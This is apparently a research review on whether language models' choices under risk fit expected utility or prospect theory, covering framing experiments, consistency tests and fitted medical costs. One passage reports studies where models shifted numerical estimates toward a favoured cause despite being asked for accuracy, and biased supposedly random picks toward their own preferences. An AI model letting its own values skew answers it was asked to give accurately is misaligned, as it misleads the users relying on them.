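| Students, 1992 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | – | Tversky and Kahneman |
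| GPT-4 | above students' | above 1 | below students' | R² 0.99 | Ross and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above students' | below 1 | below students' | R² 0.92 | Ross and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, personas | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.50 | none | Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B, personas | 1.005 | 0.996 | 1.03 | none | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.062 | 0.932 | 1.542 | none | Corazzini and colleagues |
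| Qwen2.5 32B, personas | 1.091 | 0.600 | 0.800 | R² 0.87 for gains, 0.61 for the rest | Corazzini and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | same | 0.010 | pseudo-R² 0.092 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | same | 0.570 | pseudo-R² 0.132 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | same | 0.010 | pseudo-R² 0.116 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | same | 1.909 | pseudo-R² 0.067 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
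| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | same | 1.213 | pseudo-R² 0.225 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.447 | same | 4.000 | pseudo-R² 0.206 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | same | 1.499 | pseudo-R² 0.225 | Wang, Lin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | same | not estimated | correlation 1.00 | Ge and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.33 | same | not estimated | correlation 1.00 | Ge and colleagues |
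| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | about 1 | not estimated | about 1 | none | Tak and colleagues |

Two studies tested Qwen2.5 32B without a persona. One found a strongly concave curve for gains (an exponent of 0.598), and the other found a slightly convex one (1.062). Both used essentially the same model, so the difference probably comes from the gambles and the fitting methods.

The exponents for the last two models from Ge and colleagues imply a concave curve for gains in one case and a convex one in the other, yet both fits predict held-out choices almost perfectly. Reasoning models in that study usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, with little randomness. The study used only three basic pairs of prospects, so many different exponents can reproduce such choices, and neither value is good evidence about the curve's shape.

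### A pattern that neither theory matched

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) mapped one model's preferences directly instead of fitting parameters. In each of 3,000 rounds, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose between two gambles, each paying $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and was paired with a new, randomly generated one, so gambles the model liked more stayed longer. If choices follow the logistic rule, the logarithm of how often the model chooses a gamble rises linearly with the gamble's utility.

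Under expected utility, the lines connecting equally good gambles on such a map must be straight and parallel. If the utility of $0 is 0, of $50 is u and of $100 is 1, then moving one percentage point of probability from $50 to $0 requires moving u/(1 − u) points from $50 to $100 to compensate. This is 1 point for linear utility and 2.4 for square-root utility. For any given u, this amount is the same for every gamble, which makes the lines straight and parallel. Under prospect theory, probability weighting bends them and makes them fan out.

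Gemma's map resembled neither pattern. If that result is right, changing the curvature of the utility function would not make expected utility theory fit, because the theory predicts parallel straight lines for any curvature. The evidence against prospect theory is weaker. Zhu and colleagues drew its predictions with fixed parameters (α = 0.88 and γ = 0.52) instead of fitting them to Gemma, and compared the maps by eye. The experiment also had no losses, so it tested probability weighting but not the reference point.

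The same model gave a very different map when asked how much it would pay for each gamble. The smaller Gemma 2 2B always took the riskier option in four classic choices, two with gains and two with losses. Prospect theory with typical human parameters predicts gambling in only two of them. The model may favor risk, or it may favor option A, which is the gamble's label in the printed prompt.

### Reference point or extra parameters

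Prospect theory could fit language models' choices well because the models treat outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, or because the theory has more parameters. Maximising the average payoff with some noise requires one parameter, and CRRA utility with noise requires two. Prospect theory usually requires four to six, which can end up fitting noise, position bias or a general reluctance to gamble.

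The second explanation is more likely on the present evidence. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared prospect theory only with random guessing, and most of the other studies in the table didn't compare it with any rival theory. Where the estimates are most credible, as with Qwen3, the exponents and λ are near 1. Prospect theory then makes the same predictions as average payoffs, and the reference point doesn't affect them. In the experiments by Marks and Vollberg, where λ was mostly near 1, a fixed bonus for certainty could explain why the models preferred the sure option at ties, without any reference point.

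Researchers could test whether zero is the models' reference point by fitting prospect theory with its kink at zero, then refitting it with the kink at −$50 or +$50. All three versions have the same number of parameters, so the comparison would be fair. If zero is the reference point, the version with its kink there should predict held-out choices best. Researchers could also compare that version with rank-dependent utility, which keeps probability weighting but uses one utility curve for both gains and losses.

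New gambles could separate the explanations more directly. Suppose a model refuses an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100. Adding $200 to every outcome gives it a choice between a sure $200 and an even chance of $320 or $100, with no losses. If both exponents are 1 and λ is 1.5, the model should now take the gamble, because it averages $210. If a CARA curve explains the first refusal, the model should refuse again, because adding the same sum to every payoff doesn't change a CARA chooser's decisions. Researchers could also test the reference point without changing the stakes, by describing the same final sums as gains or as losses.

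## Experiments that change the description and keep the stakes

Describing the same final sums first as gains and then as losses is a more direct test for a reference point than fitting parameters. If a model maximises expected utility over final outcomes, the description makes no difference, whatever the shape of its utility curve. If it follows prospect theory, it should choose the safe option when the sums are described as gains and gamble when they are described as losses. Many language models do this. But the original experiments are famous, so the models may have learned the usual answers in training. Most of these tests also offer two options with the same average payoff, so any small influence can change the answer.

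### Two prompts with the same outcomes

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models Kahneman and Tversky's original pair of problems, with the sums in dollars. In each prompt, they told the model that it had received a gift on top of whatever it owned, then offered it a choice.

| Version | Gift | Sure option | Gamble (even chances) | Final sum, sure option | Final sum, gamble |
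|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $1,000 | win $500 | win $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
| Loss | $2,000 | lose $500 | lose $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

With square-root utility, the sure option scores 38.7 and the gamble 38.2 in both versions, so the chooser picks the sure option both times. With u(x) = x², the sure option scores 2.25 million and the gamble 2.5 million, so the chooser gambles both times. A noisy chooser's answers may vary, but over many answers it should pick the sure option equally often in both versions.

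In prospect theory, value depends on the change in wealth, not on the initial gift. With an exponent of 0.88, a gain of $500 has a value of 237 and a gain of $1,000 has a value of 436, so without probability weighting an even chance of $1,000 is worth 218. The sure $500 is therefore better than the gamble. For the same reason, a sure loss of $500 is worse than an even chance of losing $1,000. The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the value of both losing options equally, so the pair tests whether the value curve is convex for losses, not whether losses weigh more than gains.

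The test can refute a utility function over final outcomes but not prospect theory. A model that gives the same answer both times could still follow prospect theory if its exponents are 1 or if it counts the gift as part of its winnings.

### Models that switch

Bini and colleagues put both versions in one prompt, told the model to treat them separately, and collected 100 answers from each of twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss every time. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both versions every time, as a chooser with a concave utility curve would. Bini and colleagues classified only the Llama pattern as rational and gambling in both versions as "other". But gambling in both is just as consistent with expected utility, because a chooser with a convex utility curve would do it.

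Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on later models with four scenarios. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. The safe option saves 200 of them, and the risky option has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600. A mirrored version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so 400 people die for certain under the safe option. The other scenarios put a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of municipal equipment and 600 hectares of land at risk. The models answered without reasoning first. In some conditions, they could pick up to four short information cards about the options to read.

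| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models moved in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and four of them switched from mostly safe to mostly risky choices. No utility function over final outcomes, concave or not, can produce these gaps. For comparison, the gap between Kahneman and Tversky's two groups of people was 53 points.

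The smaller gaps after reading cards are harder to interpret. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the risky option, such as side effects or delays. When nearly all choices under gain wording are already safe, such reasons can only raise the share of safe choices under loss wording, which narrows the gap even if the wording still matters. Chandramouli and Gernand also note that the prompt's format changed once cards were available. GPT-4o mini's gap did not narrow.

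### When the situation changes too

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote new scenarios so that models could not have seen them in training. Each had three options with the same average payoff: a sure 0.5 points, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, and a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. The points stood for things such as market share, career progress and territory. Payne ran each version 25 times on five models, scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest, and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. A positive difference means the model chose riskier options under loss wording, as prospect theory predicts.

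| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.64 | +1.68 | +1.80 | +1.84 | +1.40 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.56 | +0.64 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.13 | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
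| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.37 | −0.52 |

The championship game shows the biggest effect but provides the weakest evidence, because its two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, so a sure half-point lead is enough to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and preventing two more points can't save it. A coach who cares only about winning would play safe in the first version and have nothing to lose by gambling in the second, even without a reference point. The military scenarios have a milder form of this problem, because one version is about recovering territory that rightfully belongs to the model's own state and the other is about expanding into disputed territory.

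Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. The models said they were indifferent in 396 of 400 answers, with no difference between gains and losses. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. But Payne had defined value as linear, V(Δ) = Δ, and asked for the option with the highest expected value. Indifference was the correct answer to that question, so the result doesn't show what the models would prefer without the instruction.

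In a more informative follow-up, Payne required a choice, and both models took the sure option every time in both versions. In one answer, o3 wrote that the risk-free option was a natural way to break the tie. This pattern, like the similar one in Marks and Vollberg's models, doesn't require a curved utility function.

### Wins turned into losses

Ge and colleagues made their loss versions by putting "lose" in front of each amount, which changes the stakes as well as the description. One of their pairs offers an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The gamble averages 4,000, so someone who compares averages takes the gamble when the amounts are gains and the sure loss of 3,500 when they are losses. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts the opposite choice in both cases.

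Across all the questions, the choices of the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for the human participants.

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss wording and that conversational models were more sensitive to it than people. Their score for this is hard to interpret because it measures only whether a chooser's preference reverses when gains become losses. On the pair above, a chooser who compares averages and one who follows prospect theory would both reverse and get a perfect score. Someone with a concave curve might take the sure amount both times and look inconsistent, and so would a model that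 always picks the first option. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models, so part of their apparent sensitivity to wording may be position bias. The better evidence against a human-like reference point in reasoning models is that they reversed in the direction of the higher average.

In another condition, the models saw only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, with no probabilities. The leading reasoning models' choices changed moderately. The conversational models favoured the option with the higher average payoff much less than before, and their choices became somewhat closer to people's, while people favoured that option more. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the lists give different information. A prize with a 10 per cent chance is missing from about one in eight lists of 20 payoffs, so a short list can misrepresent the lottery.

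Asking for a one-sentence justification also moved most models' choices closer to the higher average, but asking for a mathematical justification often moved them further away again.

### Copying reported behaviour

Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model might switch its choice because it has learned how people answered. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested the related possibility that models copy whatever behaviour a text attributes to people, using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B with 100 runs per condition.

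In one experiment, the prompt described a fictitious study of coin-toss bets, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $7. In one condition the people in the study were loss-averse, and in the other they were "gain seeking", accepting even a bet with equal stakes. The model then had to choose which bets it would accept itself. Qwen's λ averaged 1.74 after the first description and about 0.93 after the second. By Yechiam and Tarabeih's formula, a chooser who accepts a $3 loss but refuses a $4 loss has a λ of 1.75, and one who accepts $6 but refuses $7 has a λ of 0.93. Most people in the two fictitious studies began to refuse at these same points, so Qwen seems to have copied the majority bet by bet. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.07 to about 1.24.

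The size of the fictitious study, 43 participants or 10,583, made almost no difference. In a separate experiment with two invented currencies of equal value, the prompt described people choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. The models then favoured Tenits, although choosing the larger sum reveals no preference between the currencies.

Real research had a similar effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed the models one of three abstracts that reviewed studies of loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 with the abstract that reported the strongest loss aversion in people (λ = 1.96) and 1.04 with the one that reported the weakest (λ = 1.07). With no abstract it was 1.09, about what a model would score by comparing averages and declining ties. Qwen's λ moved only from 1.05 to 1.17. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect may come from following that instruction,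 which the first experiment did not include.

Bini and colleagues found something similar while trying to make models more rational. They started from a prompt that told the model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Adding step-by-step instructions to apply "a globally concave utility function" to total wealth had no reliable effect. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. They suggest that the extra text overloaded the models. It seems more likely that the models copied the mistakes they had read about, since the step-by-step instructions also added a lot of text and did much less harm.

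Neither result shows that models recall the experiments when the prompt doesn't mention them. Yechiam and Tarabeih also used bets that mix gains and losses, not two descriptions of the same outcomes.

### Reference point, recall or wording

If models have a reference point that works as it does in people, they should gamble more when outcomes are worded as losses, in new problems as well as published ones. If they are remembering published problems, the effect should be strongest on those problems and close copies of them. If they are just sensitive to wording, their answers should change in either direction, and wording changes unrelated to gains and losses should affect them too.

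Bini and colleagues' results count against word-for-word recall. The researchers also used two problems from the same 1979 paper, one offering a choice between a 0.1 per cent chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $5, and the other offering the same choice with losses. Most people gamble on the gain and accept the small sure loss. None of the four most advanced models in the study ever gave that pair of answers, though a model that remembered the published results should have reproduced both this pattern and the earlier one. Three of the four matched only the earlier pattern. That could be because they had learned a vaguer lesson, that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, or because they had a reference point without human-like probability weighting.

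Chandramouli and Gernand's results fit a reference point well, since six models all moved in the same direction. They also fit the vaguer kind of recall, because the disease scenario is a version of a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, and the other three scenarios keep its structure, with 600 units at risk and a third of them safe.

Another possible and simpler explanation for these scenarios is that a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the statement doesn't mention the other 400. Payne cites work by David Mandel in which the effect in people largely disappeared once he accounted for how they interpret such numbers. The money problems avoid this ambiguity because they state every payoff, and three of Bini and colleagues' four most advanced models switched on those problems too.

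Payne argues that a memorised rule, such as "gamble when losing", would have affected every scenario equally, and that models instead picked up human habits of judgement from ordinary language. The variation between scenarios is evidence against a simple memorised rule, but it is equally evidence against a general reference point, because all five models took less risk under loss wording in the career scenario. That reversal suggests the models were responding to what each story implies about sensible behaviour. For example, a guaranteed job in a stable field sounds prudent when an industry is collapsing.

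Other experiments confirm that wording matters a great deal in general. *R.U.Psycho?* found that most models judged a classic moral dilemma differently after a rewording that kept its meaning, though this could reflect recall of the famous version as well as sensitivity to wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on high-stakes advice. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise the result: stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than between opposite firm recommendations, which looks more like general sensitivity to wording than the effect prospect theory predicts.

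For models that answer without reasoning, the evidence best supports the explanation that they have learned to associate the language of loss with taking risks. The details of a story can strengthen or reverse this association. It is still unclear whether the association comes from published experiments or from human writing in general. Researchers could find out by training a model on text that excludes the experiments and everything written about them.

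### Newer and reasoning models

The studies seem to disagree about whether models become more or less like people as they advance. Bini and colleagues found that advanced models gave human-like answers to six preference questions 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors. They suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. But their newest models date from 2024 and none was a reasoning model, so the trend may not have continued. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved less like people than conversational models did, and their comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause.

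Payne, on the other hand, found that reasoning made no systematic difference. Claude Sonnet 4 gave similar results with and without it in nearly every scenario. In the military scenarios, o3 usually calculated that the options had equal averages, yet it still took more risk when they were described as losses.

These findings are compatible. All of Payne's options had the same average, so calculating it gave o3 no reason to prefer one, and the story could determine its choice. Ge and colleagues' options had different averages, though one pair differed by only about 1 per cent, so calculating them did give models a reason to prefer one. Reasoning may therefore make models ignore the description when one option has a higher average, but not when the averages are equal.

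Giving the two options slightly different average outcomes would test this. If the sure gain in Bini and colleagues' pair were $480 and the sure loss $520, the safe option would always end at $1,480 and the gamble would still average $1,500. A model that compares averages should gamble in both versions. Prospect theory with exponents of 0.88 still predicts the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

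## Tests of whether one utility function fits at all

Suppose a language model chooses a sure $45 over an even chance of $100 or nothing under one wording of a prompt, but chooses the gamble over a sure $55 under another. If the utility of $0 is 0 and that of $100 is 1, the first choice puts the utility of $45 above 0.5, and the second puts the utility of $55 below 0.5. No utility function that increases with money can do both. A researcher who pools the answers will still get a fitted curve, probably a nearly straight one, but it won't describe the model's choices under either wording. Whether the model's utility is concave or convex therefore has to be determined separately for each wording.

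Some results already suggest this problem. For instance, adding a useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two, and some utility functions fitted to lottery choices predicted choices poorly. But erratic answers alone don't rule out a utility function, because random utility models allow for noise. Stronger evidence would be a contradiction that remains after averaging many answers, or a function that fits one kind of choice but fails on another. Several 2026 studies looked for such evidence.

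### Prices for items and prices for exchanges

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) tested whether a model's answers in dollars agree with each other. Each prompt described a user in a sentence or two, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare. In some prompts, they asked for the most this user would pay for an item. In others, they showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

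If the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, the two types of answer have to satisfy

change in B's price = (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

The study's offers included a half-star hotel room at $100 a night and a five-star room at $550. Suppose a model says the user would pay at most $60 for the first and $400 for the second (these answers are invented). The first room then costs $40 more than it is worth to the user and the second costs $150 more, so the second price would have to fall by $110 to make the two offers equally good. If the model says $200 when asked directly how far that price would have to fall, the two figures differ by $90, or 28 per cent of the average listed price. If it instead says the second room could cost $50 more, its answers also imply different preferred rooms.

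Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. For each type of item and each user description, they found the set of item values that best reproduced all the average answers, without assuming any particular relationship between an item's value and its features. The table shows the typical error that remained, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price. The last two columns cover 48 direct comparisons between the two types of question.

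| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Significant disagreements | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 31 | 2 |
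| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 20 | 1 |

Five of the models gave answers that no single set of values could explain, and this was true in each of the nine combinations of item type and user. Qwen did so in four. Qwen also had the largest errors for flights and hotels, so it probably passed more often because noisier answers make contradictions harder to detect.

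The hotels were a much stricter test than the flights and apartments, so the small errors for those two are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem. Each flight fit had 19 adjustable item values to match 38 average answers, while each hotel fit had only three to match 23.

Ford and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the values of small exchanges add up to the value of a large one. If moving from A to B is worth $50 and moving from B to C is worth another $50, moving from A to C should be worth $100. They divided a change in flight time or floor area into steps and compared the total for the steps with the model's direct answer for the whole change. With two steps, the difference was 0.5 to 8 per cent of the average price, depending on the model, and with 16 steps it was 10 to 36 per cent. Rounding the value of each step could produce this pattern.

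The study concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such answers. Strictly, the test rules out only functions that are linear in money, because it subtracts the price from the item's value. A user with diminishing marginal utility for money could fail the test and still have a single consistent utility function. But ordinary curvature is far too weak to explain the hotel results. For someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of $50,000, spending $1,000 raises the marginal utility of money by only about 2 per cent. A tight travel budget could matter more, but the user descriptions did not include one.

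### From a user's preferences to a model's own

These answers are predictions about someone else, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's own choices. A model could have settled preferences of its own and still guess inconsistently what a stranger would pay, especially from a one-sentence description. The result matters most for software that uses a model to estimate a user's utility function.

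In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose, such as answering one of two questions. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so in this respect a single utility function fits their choices better. They also had stronger preferences.

Finding the shape of a utility curve requires consistent amounts as well as a ranking without cycles. For example, a model might rate B as worth $50 more than A, C as worth $50 more than B, and C as worth $60 more than A. These answers rank the three options consistently, but the first two imply that C is worth $100 more than A, not $60.

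A model's own priorities can also change between tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open models 15 tests of how a chooser weighs its own payoff against other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. They designed five of the tests themselves and adapted the other ten from earlier research. The same models also played three games with a scripted partner. Both sets of choices were fitted with the same utility function, in which money enters as

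(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff

Without any assigned persona, all three models had an a of about 0.5 in the tests and close to 0 in the games. If each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner, the player loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one. A player with a = 0.5 still gains 0.1 in utility and contributes, while one with a = 0 keeps the token.

To rule out differences in planning ahead as an explanation, Abels and colleagues also compared predictions for the last round only. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the function fitted to the tests predicted. Functions fitted to one game still had some predictive value in the other games, so the models' priorities seem to carry over better between similar situations than from questionnaires to games.

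### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A person's utility function is usually meant to predict their behavior as well as their survey answers. If someone strongly prefers one outcome to another, we expect them to work harder for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether this holds for seven language models.

They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with four kinds of outcome: lives saved among followers of different religions, among animal species and among nationalities, and political policies. This gave 28 fits, one for each combination of model and kind of outcome. Mean held-out accuracy was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889. Some of this accuracy came from easy pairs, since a model that always prefers to save more lives is predictable when the choice is between one life and 1,000. But accuracy still averaged 0.921 for policies,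 which have no such numbers.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes. The table shows how often the first option in each comparison won, excluding ties.

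| Comparison | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More preferred or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| More preferred outcome or a standard good cause | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer in the prompt | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models did not write detectably better entries when a preferred outcome was at stake. Entries written with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than those written with nothing at stake. Larger differences in fitted utility did not improve the entries, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The effort instructions show that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognize them.

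Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way do not act as incentives. The evidence for this is strong for these writing tasks but weaker as support for a general claim. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the promised outcome. In three of the four categories, both outcomes saved lives, and a model trained to do good work for any decent cause would write equally well for either.

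Other experiments have found that models' values affect what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates at least slightly towards the side that favoured the good cause, although the prompt asked for accuracy. When asked to pick randomly between two leisure activities for a user, many models favoured the one they had rated more highly in a separate conversation. In an exploratory test, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

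The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Betley and colleagues contrasted good causes with bad ones, and a model could secure the donation just by changing a number. In the writing competition, a model had to produce better work than unknown rivals. The fitted utilities could therefore predict some behaviour outside the original choices, but researchers have to test each kind of behaviour separately. High held-out accuracy does not show that the utilities predict other behaviour, because the held-out choices use the same format as the choices used for fitting.

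### Costs implied by medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared fitted preferences with models' stated values. The researchers described patients to four models and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In separate prompts, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

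If the stated probability is p, the expected costs are:

- Diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive.
- Ruling it out: p × the cost of a false negative.
- Deferring: a fixed cost.

Suppose a false positive carries a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and deferral 0.5. The option with the lowest expected loss is to rule the condition out when p is below 12.5 per cent, to diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and to defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses from the decisions, using the logistic rule extended to three options. Losses are negative utilities, so this is another random utility model. It can estimate only the ratios between the losses.

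They also asked each model for the costs directly, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each set of costs predicts.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
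| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs usually describe the decisions much better than the stated costs do, but they have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to these same decisions. In some conditions the models also nearly always deferred, which makes a high score easier to get. In three of the four medical domains, though, the costs Llama stated for particular patients matched its decisions better than the fitted costs did.

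The wording of the question about costs may account for part of the gap, because the question was what the relative costs "should be", not which costs explain the model's own decisions. A doctor could likewise think missed diagnoses should count for more than they do in practice. Still, predictions of these models' decisions based on the stated costs would often be wrong.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to whether one function fits. In this condition, the prompt included the probability that the model had given in a separate conversation. This should not change how bad a missed diagnosis or a delay is. Yet the models deferred less, and the fitted cost of deferral rose relative to the cost of a false positive. Under each prompt, a set of costs fitted the decisions well, but the costs differed between prompts. This may be partly because the deferral question was whether the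 model could make a decision, and a stated probability may have made "yes" seem more appropriate.

### Whether people do any better

Human choices fail similar tests, and economists fit utility functions to them anyway. People's choices in Kahneman and Tversky's gain and loss problems are one example, and most people in the experiment Aguiar and Kashaev used violated GARP. Context also affects people and models in similar ways. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model it tested was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure, such as buying a special treat, than when it suggested practical use. On average, the pleasure cues more than doubled the rate of premium choices. Cues like these shift people's choices in the same direction.

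Economists keep using fitted functions because a function can be wrong in general and still predict well in a particular market. Yamin and colleagues point out that the logistic model in the medical study is by far the most common model of this kind in applied work. Inconsistency is also a matter of degree. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom have serious preference cycles once researchers account for noise. Nobody has yet asked people the hotel and flight questions, so we don't know whether the models' answers are less consistent than people's.

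The reply is a good defence of fitting utility functions to models, but it doesn't support a general claim about the shape of those functions. Economists face the same difficulty with people, because the estimated curvature of people's utility functions varies widely between trade-offs. There is no reason to expect a curve fitted to a model's lottery choices to apply any better to its other choices.

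### What a good local fit is useful for

A utility function that predicts well in one task can forecast further choices of the same kind. For example, a company that uses a model to choose between hotel rooms could fit a function to the model's past choices and predict how the model will respond to new prices, as long as the prompt stays the same. If the prompt changes, the company should test the predictions again.

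Fitted functions can also show when a model's decisions differ from what its user wants. A hospital could compare the costs fitted in the medical study with its own preferred costs to see whether a model defers too often. The fitted costs also helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve when the prompt specified the preferred costs, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvements. They were misleading for prompts that supplied accurate probabilities, where the correlation was −0.26, because these prompts also changed the implied costs.

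*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks, then trained a linear formula to predict them from the models' internal activations. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for a task's description had a large effect on which task the model completed. The fitted utilities therefore helped locate something that influences the choice, which is stronger evidence than predictive accuracy alone. The experiment covered only choices between tasks, so it does not show that the same vector governs choices about money.
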